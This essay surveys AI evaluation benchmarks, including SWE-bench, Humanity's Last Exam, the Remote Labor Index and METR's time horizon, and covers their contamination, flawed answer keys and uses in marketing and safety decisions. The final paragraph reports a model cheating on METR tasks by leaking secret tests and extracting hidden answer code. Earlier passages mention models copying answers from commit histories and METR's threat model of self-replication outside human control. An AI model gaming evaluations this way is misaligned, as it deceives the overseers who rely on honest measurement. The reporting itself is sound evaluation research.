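- GPT-5.2, given part of one sentence from a Django issue, produced the repair, including the right function and the exact new condition.
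- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and the function that a repair to the astronomy library Astropy had changed, and quoted a programmer's comment from the code word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash, given little more than a task's identifier, reproduced details of the issue and the corrected pattern for checking usernames.

This is good evidence that each company's training data contained some of the tasks or their solutions. OpenAI's conclusion that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark is plausible, but the published evidence does not measure how much exposure raised each score. OpenAI published examples but no count of how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall, and it did not compare scores on memorised and unfamiliar tasks.

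OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. Anthropic kept reporting it for a time. An R&D World table compiled from company documents lists 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview and 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5, but no score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Mythos 5 failed only about 22 tasks, so it must have passed at least 60 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers had judged flawed. It may have memorized the fixes or become good at guessing what maintainers would do, or the reviewers may have been too strict. A score this high on a benchmark with so many known flaws is hard to accept as a measure of coding ability.

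### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified until OpenAI and others could build better tests. Scale AI had designed SWE-bench Pro to be harder and less exposed to training data. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a public set of 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, whereas SWE-bench Verified used only Python. According to Devtake's *OpenAI retires SWE-bench Verified*, the average task requires changing 107 lines of code across 4.1 files.

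Scale AI tried to prevent contamination mainly through its choice of code. Some of the projects are proprietary, so their code is not on the public internet. Others have "copyleft" licences, which require anyone who distributes software based on the code to share their own code on the same terms, so a company may prefer not to train on it. This seems to have partly worked. When OpenAI ran its interrogation method on the new test, it found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model could reproduce a complete repair.

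Both safety researchers and product teams adopted SWE-bench Pro, as they had SWE-bench Verified. The Center for AI Safety added it to a public dashboard meant to inform discussions of AI safety, and ran every model in the same simple scaffold to compare them fairly.

Scores on the public set of SWE-bench Pro rose faster, from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, whereas SWE-bench Verified had taken about 15 months to go from 33.2% to 80.9%. SWE-bench Pro was one of the leading results when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* lists 80.3% for Fable 5, 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, 58.6% for GPT-5.5 and 54.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. R&D World attributes the 80.3% to Mythos 5 and lists 80.0% for Fable 5.

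A month later, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, less than five months after telling other developers to switch. Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026) dates the announcement to July 9, 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

The audit began with an automated filter, which checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways. In one review, AI agents inspected each project's code and ran its tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public set). In the other, five software engineers looked at each task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). The estimate of 30% lies between the two results. No engineers reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter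 passed, so any faults it missed are not counted.

Some of the faults were the same as before. Many tests enforced details or requirements that the instructions left out, and a few instructions pointed models towards the wrong behaviour. OpenAI also found tests that covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, and the agents considered it the main fault in 4.1%.

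Lenient tests raise scores and strict tests lower them, so nobody can correct a published score by adding or subtracting 30%. But if about 220 of the 731 tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least 75 of the broken ones. Some of those passes would be incomplete repairs that lenient tests accepted.

Copying may account for others. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already removed SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models were finding the answers in the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes. A model can do this without remembering the repair from training.

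In the Sina article, critics accuse OpenAI of rejecting the benchmark because Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had just overtaken it. OpenAI did have a commercial reason to discredit a ranking in which it trailed, but the timing is weak evidence for the accusation, since GPT-5.5 was already more than 20 points behind Anthropic's models in June. Others had also found faults in the benchmark independently. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an audit of the whole set that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable, some because the tests required the exact class names that the maintainers had used. Its author had reported the problem to the benchmark's makers and received no reply.

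In its report on SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI attributes such faults, and similar ones in SWE-bench Verified, to the use of material from open-source projects. Programmers write issues and pull requests for colleagues who know the project and can ask questions. Without those conversations, a task often has an incomplete specification and a test that accepts only one particular answer. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for testing models, though this approach has drawbacks too. The company also says it uses coding results in decisions under the Preparedness Framework, so a faulty test could distort its safety decisions as well as its advertising.

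### Coding tests in launch tables since the audits

By late 2026 the major launches had moved to other coding tests. The coding rows in Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2 are FrontierCode 2.0, on which the model scores 49.1%, and FrontierSWE v2, on which it scores 69.9%. The table includes no version of SWE-bench. OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, features Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work. OpenAI cited FrontierCode 2.0 when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that Sol, the cheaper model, came within half a point of Astra on that test at about a fifth of the cost.

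FrontierCode addresses a weakness that the audits exposed, because its grading does not depend only on the tests from an old pull request. Open-source maintainers write detailed criteria for each task. A solution that fails an essential criterion gets zero, and any other solution gets a weighted score for correctness and design. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports stricter criteria and larger tasks, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines of code on average than in version 1.1.

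The harder tasks in version 2.0 spread the models out again. The six models that Cognition compares scored between 47.0% and 54.6% on version 1.1, and between 23.9% and 45.5% on version 2.0. The wider spread helps customers choose between products and helps Cognition choose models for its own coding agent. But Cognition built the test to assess how well models serve users, and a score of 45% on it does not correspond to any capability threshold, whereas OpenAI had loosely tied SWE-bench Verified to a level of risk.

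## Humanity's Last Exam from expert yardstick to leaderboard, 2025 to 2026

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. The two organisations released the first version in January 2025, when leading models were already doing well on older tests such as GPQA. At the time, the best score on the full exam was 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 using tools.

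### Why a safety nonprofit made an academic exam

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said the idea for Humanity's Last Exam came from a conversation with Elon Musk, who thought existing benchmarks were too easy, according to Wikipedia's article on the exam. Those benchmarks included MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects that Hendrycks had helped create.

The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that they had two reasons for making the exam. The first is that MMLU was saturated, with leading models already scoring above 90%. The second is that the makers wanted scientists and policymakers to have a "common reference point" for discussing how AI is developing, what risks it may pose and what rules it needs. Scale AI's announcement was closer to advertising.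 In it, Summer Yue, the company's research director, said the makers had engineered "what might be the ultimate test".

These reasons make HLE a safety project only in a loose sense. Governments can prepare better if they know how quickly models are approaching expert knowledge. But the makers did not describe a threat the exam would detect, and no score on it requires a safeguard. They also barred questions about weapons of mass destruction, the area of expert knowledge that worries risk assessors most. They warned that a high score alone would not show that a model could do research autonomously. Some people concerned about AI safety doubted that the exam helped at all, arguing on a forum that such tests mainly give developers a target to optimize for.

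The part of HLE most relevant to safety is its measure of calibration, which gets much less attention than accuracy. Models have to state their confidence in each answer, from 0% to 100%, and the calibration error is the typical gap between this confidence and their actual accuracy. In early 2025, OpenAI's o1 had an accuracy of 8% and a calibration error of 83 points, so it must have been roughly 90% sure of answers that were nearly all wrong. GPT-5's error was 50 points. People who rely on a model for questions they cannot check need to know how far to trust its confidence, but Anthropic's launch table for Fable 5.2 gives only accuracy.

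### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

The Center for AI Safety opened a worldwide call for questions on September 15, 2024, according to the software company IntuitionLabs. Scale AI funded $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question made it into the exam could also become a co-author of the paper. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed.

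Each question had to be original and come with a detailed solution and a short answer that a program could check. A quick web search should not turn up the answer. About a quarter of the final questions are multiple choice, with at least five options, and the rest require an exact answer. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam. Questions in other subjects include one that asks for a translation of an inscription on a Roman tombstone and one that asks how many tendons a small bone in a hummingbird supports.

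Before a person could submit a question, several leading models tried to answer it, and it went forward only if they failed. For multiple-choice questions, the models had to do worse on average than random guessing. The makers logged more than 70,000 attempts. The models failed on about 13,000 of these, which went to human reviewers.

The reviewers had graduate degrees in relevant fields. In the first round, one to three of them commented on each question and helped the writer improve it. About 6,000 candidates remained after that round. In the second round, organisers and expert reviewers chose which questions to include. The first public release had 3,000 questions.

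After the release, the makers paid people to report errors and removed faulty questions. Scale AI also used models with web search to look for questions whose answers were too easy to find online, and replaced some of the removed questions with others held in reserve. The public set now has 2,500 questions.

The makers also keep a held-out set of questions. A model that does much better on the public questions than on the held-out ones has probably learned some of the answers. The *Nature* article lists models released after the exam separately, because their developers had access to the public questions.

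### How a test of difficulty selects wrong answers

The filter did not distinguish hard questions from questions with wrong answer keys. If a writer submitted a wrong answer, a model that reasoned correctly would be marked wrong, and the question would pass as difficult.

Judging by the makers' own numbers, this effect could be strong. Of 70,000 attempts, 13,000 (about 19%) got through the filter and went to reviewers. If 5% of all attempts had a wrong answer key, and all of those stumped the models, they would account for 3,500 of the 13,000, or 27%. In general, if a share *p* of attempts are faulty and a share *s* of all attempts get through, up to *p*/*s* of the surviving questions are faulty. The 5% is only an illustration, but a fairly small error rate among writers can become a large one in the exam.

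Human review should have reduced the problem, but Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) told reviewers for *Humanity's Last Exam* that they need not fully verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. Few people can check a research-level proof or track down an obscure biological claim that quickly. Question writers could also win prizes for questions that models failed, which gave them a reason to include traps.

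One faulty question concerned speculative decoding, a way to speed up a language model. A "draft" model proposes the next pieces of text, and a "target" model accepts or rejects them. The question asked how often the target accepts the proposals if both are the same model. The answer should be "always", because the two assign the same probability to every piece of text. The original answer key gave a rate below 1 because small differences in how chips do arithmetic can change the probabilities slightly, so a model that answered according to the algorithm would have been marked wrong.

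Other questions were ambiguous. One was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002 as a share of all terrestrial matter, and the listed answer was oganesson. FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents to search scientific literature, objected that people have made only a few atoms of oganesson, that it may be solid and that scientists do not count it as part of terrestrial matter.

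### What the audits found

FutureHouse found these problems while testing its own agents on HLE, then checked all 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) explains that FutureHouse used an AI agent called Crow and independent experts to compare the official answers with published research. Published work directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The verdict on the remaining 20% depended on how one interpreted the question. FutureHouse released the questions that passed its checks as HLE Bio/Chem Gold, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

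The exam's makers, Phan and colleagues, responded by commissioning their own review of questions in biology, chemistry and health. Experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25% when a single dissenting reviewer was enough to count an answer as disputed, a rule the makers considered closer to FutureHouse's method. They estimated a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole exam and argued that experts disagree about as often on other difficult benchmarks. They also started HLE-Rolling, a version they can keep correcting.

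The two sides are closer than their figures of 30% and 18% make them appear. FutureHouse may have counted some correct answers as wrong, because contributors could draw on unpublished research that contradicts older papers. The makers also had a reason to prefer the stricter definition of an error. Even on their estimate, about 385 of the 2,500 questions have a disputed answer. If all those answers are wrong, a model that is always right would score about 85%, and Fable 5.2 is within 11 points of that.

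Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, checked the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Some corrections affected only the written solution, which does not count towards a model's score. The team then tested models on the text-only questions before and after the corrections.

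| Model | Original HLE | Corrected HLE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% |

The corrections raised every model's score by about 8 to 12 points and broke one tie, but otherwise left the ranking unchanged. The errors had made models look less capable than they were. As with the impossible tasks in SWE-bench, that matters little in a launch table, but it would have misled a policymaker who wanted to know how close AI is to expert knowledge. The corrected scores may be slightly too high, though, because Zhai and colleagues used answers from several models as evidence when repairing questions. Human experts made the final decisions, but some new answer keys may still favour answers that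 models tend to give.

The makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions split equally between reasoning and knowledge. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the original exam with HLE-Diamond in version 5 of its index of model capabilities, where the new set counts for 10% of the total. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* specifies that models get one attempt at each HLE-Diamond question and no tools. It now lists the original exam and GPQA Diamond as legacy tests. HLE-Diamond should be more accurate, but its questions are not private, so developers can still train on them.

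### Scores with and without tools

In the first results, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. These scores were low partly because the makers chose questions that the leading models of the time had failed, so such models were bound to score low whatever their general knowledge. They scored above zero mainly because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. The makers cautioned that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

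Later scores are reported either without tools, so that a model has to rely on its training and reasoning, or with tools that let it look things up and run calculations. The table below combines results for 2025 from the exam's makers with model developers' figures for 2026, which R&D World and Anthropic list.

| Date | Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | o1 | 8.0% | – |
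| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | – |
| 2025 | GPT-5 | 25.3% | – |
| By June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% |
| By June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% |
| By June 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 74.2% |

Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. Models without tools seem to have done so a few months later than that, since the best one in Alibaba's February 2026 tests still scored near 40% on the original questions.

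Comparing the first and last rows somewhat exaggerates the improvement, because o1 had no tools. In the four cases with both scores, tools added between 5.5 and 10.8 points. If they help Fable 5.2 about as much, it would score roughly 63% to 69% without them, so most of the rise since 2025 would not come from tools. Tools can still change the order of models with close scores. Mythos 5 is 2.2 points ahead of Mythos Preview without tools and 0.2 points behind with them.

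"With tools" can also cover a great deal of computing. A summary, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, of one of Anthropic's system cards lists what Mythos Preview could use: web search, retrieval of web pages, code execution and up to 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) of working material. Because the exam's questions are public, a model with web access might find the answers online. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss HLE, had another model, Claude Opus 4.6, read every transcript for signs of copying, and marked confirmed cases as wrong. These precautions are sensible, but they cannot catch answers that a model memorised in training.

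Safeguards affect the score too. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 53% in an independent test and refused 9% of the questions. If the testers counted refusals as wrong, Fable 5 answered about 58% of the remaining questions correctly, close to the 59.0% Anthropic reported for Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model.

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave HLE scores with and without tools. Its launch post made a much broader claim, calling Fable 5 "state-of-the-art on nearly all tested benchmarks". By November, the launch table for Fable 5.2 had a single HLE row, with tools, labelled "Multidisciplinary reasoning". Fable 5.2 led with 74.2%, against 67.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Customers will usually have tools switched on, so this is a reasonable way to compare products. But the label is misleading, because many HLE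 questions depend on specialised knowledge, and a model that can search the web also gets credit for finding it. "Humanity's Last Exam" claimed only to measure performance on closed-ended academic questions.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index (RLI) in October 2025. Scores on exams such as HLE were rising, but they did not measure how much paid work AI could take over. Mazeika and colleagues hoped the index would provide better evidence for the debate about automation and help people prepare for its effects on jobs. Like HLE, the index was meant to inform public decisions, but no score on it triggers a safeguard.

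The index consists of 240 paid projects that freelancers had completed in fields such as architecture, animation and game development. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. Human evaluators compare the result with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The index leaves out jobs that require talking to the client or working in a team, so the rate does not represent all freelance work.

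The best agent in the original study passed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). In Anthropic's launch table of November 2026, which lists the index under "Knowledge work", Fable 5.2 scores 41.3% (99 projects), compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 21.3% for Opus 5.5. Most of the table uses each model's highest setting, but Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 at "high effort" on this test, so it might be able to score higher.

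The RLI has moved into advertising with less distortion than HLE, because buyers and people worried about jobs both want to know which projects an agent can finish to a professional standard. The small number of projects limits the comparison between models. A score of 41.3% on 240 projects has a standard error of √(0.413 × 0.587 / 240), or about 3.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of roughly 6 points either way. Fable 5.2's 20-point lead is far too large to be due to chance, but the half-point difference between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra amounts to one project.

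## METR's time horizon as a public yardstick of AI progress, 2025 to 2026

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model has a given chance of completing, usually 50%. METR introduced the measure in March 2025 to track abilities that could make AI systems dangerous. Its chart of time horizons against models' release dates became one of the best-known pictures of AI progress. The leading models had a horizon of around 50 minutes on the first version of the chart, and about a working week by November 2026.

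### Why METR measured software work

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) gives two examples of what a sufficiently capable AI might do. It might develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or copy itself and adapt outside human control. Either would take a long series of complex steps without human help. Many developers had also promised in their safety frameworks to choose safeguards based on measured abilities, and METR wanted measurements good enough to support those decisions.

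METR chose mainly software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. To keep operating outside its developer's control, a model would need to gain access to computers, install its own software there and keep it running. A model skilled in machine learning could help build more capable successors. These tasks are also practical to test because an agent can do them by typing commands and a program can score the result.

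Existing benchmarks saturated quickly, and none could compare GPT-2, from 2019, with a reasoning model such as o1. Selecting questions that leading models failed, as Humanity's Last Exam did, also biases any comparison between models and people. METR mostly chose realistic tasks without trying to make them as hard as possible, and measured each task's difficulty by how long a person needs to complete it.

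### From working times to a time horizon

METR's first suite had 170 tasks. Most of the longer ones came from HCAST, a collection that covers software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. Another seven came from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour machine-learning research problems. METR also wrote 66 tasks that take a person less than a minute, so that it could measure models from before 2023. Kwa and colleagues give these examples:

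| Task | Human time |
|---|---|
| Choose which of four files is a shell script | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a script to convert data between formats, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster | 8 hours |

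METR measures how long a task takes by paying skilled professionals to do it as fast as they can. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than the ordinary average does. If one engineer needs 30 minutes and another needs 2 hours, the geometric mean is 60 minutes (the square root of 30 × 120), while the ordinary average is 75.

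METR leaves failed attempts out when it calculates how long tasks take humans. Of the 558 attempts in the group that included HCAST, 286 succeeded. For tasks without a reliable human time, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task.

To test a model, METR adjusts a scaffold for it on a small development set, then runs the resulting agent six times on each task in a larger test set. Staff look for runs in which the agent cheated and check whether its computing allowance was large enough. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

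METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve often used for probabilities, to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because of the logarithms, each doubling of task length changes the exponent by the same amount. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 1/2.

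Suppose b is 0.7 and h is 4 hours. A 1-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so p = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4)), or about 80%. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer, so p is about 20%. This model's 80% horizon is therefore about one hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. In METR's first results, 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which corresponds to a b of about 0.6.

A model with a 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length may still succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose time horizon it then put at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

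Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, found a similar pattern across 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). In 83% of the cases they examined, all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome, whereas METR's type of statistical model, which treats runs as independent, would predict about 60%. Running an agent six times on one task is therefore much less informative than running it once on six different tasks, and more runs cannot make up for a shortage of tasks.

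### The results of March 2025

Kwa and colleagues measured 13 models released between 2019 and 2025. The best had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. The leading horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and growth may have been faster from 2024. They attributed the rise mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

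If the trend continued, models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. A working month is about 200 times as long as 50 minutes, so the increase requires between seven and eight doublings, which would take about four and a half years at seven months per doubling.

Exponential growth also makes errors in the absolute numbers less important. If METR's horizons were all ten times too long, models would reach a given horizon 3.3 doublings later, or just under two years. An error of that size is possible because the horizons depend on which people METR times. On repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours.

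Kwa and colleagues repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified, using reviewers' estimates of how long each repair would take. They again found exponential growth, with an even shorter doubling time. They suggested that the reviewers had underestimated the easier repairs, which would make the early models' horizons look too short and exaggerate the growth.

### How the chart spread

Nguyen and Fithian describe the chart's influence outside research. The *New York Times* called METR "the world's informal A.I. umpire" in 2025 and later compared the trend to Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of components on a computer chip. Jacob Steinhardt, who writes about AI safety, compared it to the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide that alerted governments to climate change. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the chart also helped prompt calls to slow AI development, including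 from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

Forecasters used the doubling time to check their expectations. ryan_greenblatt (2025) had thought that models might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025 if developers greatly scaled up reinforcement learning, a form of training, but the models fell short. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically, and concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than before, without a very large jump.

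The chart also reached policymakers. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer, calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, which synthesizes research on AI's abilities and risks.

Developers have less control over METR's time horizon than over most other measures. METR chooses which models to measure and publishes a figure only after the model is public and METR trusts the estimate. A figure may arrive weeks after a launch or not at all, so a marketing team cannot plan a launch around it. METR added GPT-5 to its chart in August 2025, the month of the launch, but later listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without a figure. Anthropic's launch table for Fable 5.2 does not include a time horizon.

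METR's work appears more regularly in risk documents. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, includes METR's summary of its pre-release tests. By November 2026, OpenAI and Google had also published data that people could use to calculate task horizons for the companies' internal work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses those data to argue that extrapolations of METR's trend greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. The time horizon became a public yardstick mostly through journalists, forecasters and campaigners, whereas GPQA and SWE-bench Verified became well known through launch tables.

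### How to game the chart

During 2025, the time horizons of the best models passed through the one-to-four-hour range. METR's suite had only 14 tasks of that length, most of them capture-the-flag or machine-learning engineering tasks. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a developer could raise its position on the chart by training on similar problems. METR had published the topics of its tasks, though it kept most of the tasks private, and companies such as Scale AI, Mercor and Surge could supply training material for both kinds of task.

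The post argues that progress on METR's chart is unlikely to carry over to other work, because METR measures exactly the skills that developers are training for. It does not accuse developers of targeting the chart, since they have other reasons to train for these skills. OpenAI had openly said that it was targeting these skills in its Codex models.

A rough calculation shows why the number of tasks matters. Suppose a model solves 7 of the 14 tasks, b is 0.7, and these tasks alone determine the horizon. One more success would raise the horizon by about a third, and two more by about 80%. The real effect is smaller because tasks of other lengths also influence the curve, but a few successes could easily change the order of two models with similar horizons.

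The post also criticises the assumption that success follows a logistic curve. METR fits two numbers, h and b, to results on tasks ranging from seconds to many hours, so a model's results on tasks of one length affect its predicted success on all the others. One of the paper's main authors accepts part of this criticism in a note for METR. If a model gets better at tasks it usually fails, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and its estimated 80% horizon can fall even though it has not got worse at anything.

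The author would prefer a more flexible curve but gives several reasons for keeping the simple one. METR wanted a method that people could easily understand, it had too few tasks to estimate many more parameters, and reproducing the results already takes about 300,000 fits. The author concedes that 170 tasks were enough at first but that the lack of tasks longer than two hours was becoming a problem. The author also sees little point in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best, since the long-run rate of growth was always the more important result.

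That is a good answer to the complaint about rankings, because a few lucky tasks make little difference to a trend in which horizons grow several thousandfold. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about training, because if every developer trains on more and more tasks like METR's, the whole trend rises and its growth rate partly measures the training effort. The METR author recognises that developers can turn any automatically scored task into training material, so a test has to be more realistic than the laboratories' own training tasks to avoid overestimating real-world performance.

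### METR's own list of limitations

A four-hour time horizon refers to work that would take a person four hours, though people often take it to mean that a model can work alone for that long. An agent that succeeds at such a task is usually several times faster than a person. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because many people could work on them at once. Its longer tasks involve steps that depend on each other, such as debugging a system in which each repair reveals a new problem.

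Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. When METR applied its method to other areas, it found similar horizons in mathematics but ones 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at its screen. The METR author put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. The method may not work at all for some tasks. OpenAI found that the price of a freelance programming job in SWE-Lancer, which should roughly reflect the hours of work, did not predict whether a model would succeed.

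A model with a two-hour horizon may not save anyone time on a two-hour job. If mistakes are serious and hard to detect, delegating the work may make sense only at a success rate of 98% or more. METR cannot estimate horizons at such high levels with its current tasks. By one calculation, a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks at each length, because even with that many, a model at that level would fail only about three. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99%, and every model's measured horizon would be zero.

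Very long horizons are harder to define. People usually work with others on projects that last months, while METR's tasks are self-contained and involve no conversation with a manager or colleague. A three-year horizon could mean that a model can replace an employee who gets regular feedback, or that it can work for three years without feedback.

An AI that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, so the doubling time should eventually shrink. Forecasts also depend heavily on when and how quickly this happens. According to the METR author, changing the one number that controls it in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model can move the arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

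### Time Horizon 1.1

METR released a larger task suite, described in *Time Horizon 1.1*, on January 29, 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. METR had found some of the old tasks confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also replaced its own testing software with Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute developed, but this had little effect on the results.

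The table shows some of the old and new estimates in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

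The estimates for older models mostly fell and those for newer models rose, so recent growth looked faster. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and since 2024 from 109 days to 89. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, though METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The measured pace of progress therefore depends partly on which tasks are in the suite.

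Another weakness was that METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. Suppose the best horizon appears to grow from 2 hours to 16, which is three doublings. If the tasks METR lists as 16 hours really take 8, the horizon has doubled only twice, and METR has overestimated the growth rate by 50%. Tom Cunningham of METR had already warned that such errors could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025.

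### Above 16 hours

The new suite was nearly out of date within weeks. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, a forecaster at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, but by March considered that much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

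Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because the benchmark was nearly saturated. It had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. To locate a 50% horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually solves and some that it usually fails. When few tasks are hard enough that the model usually fails them, small differences in the results produce very different horizons.

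In April 2026, the article *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) warned that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. METR could therefore still use the chart to show that a model had a long horizon, but not to measure its length reliably above that limit.

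In June, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run in the same basic scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts. If METR counts successful cheats as successes, the horizon includes tasks the model did not solve as intended, but if it counts them as failures, the horizon may be too short, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating.

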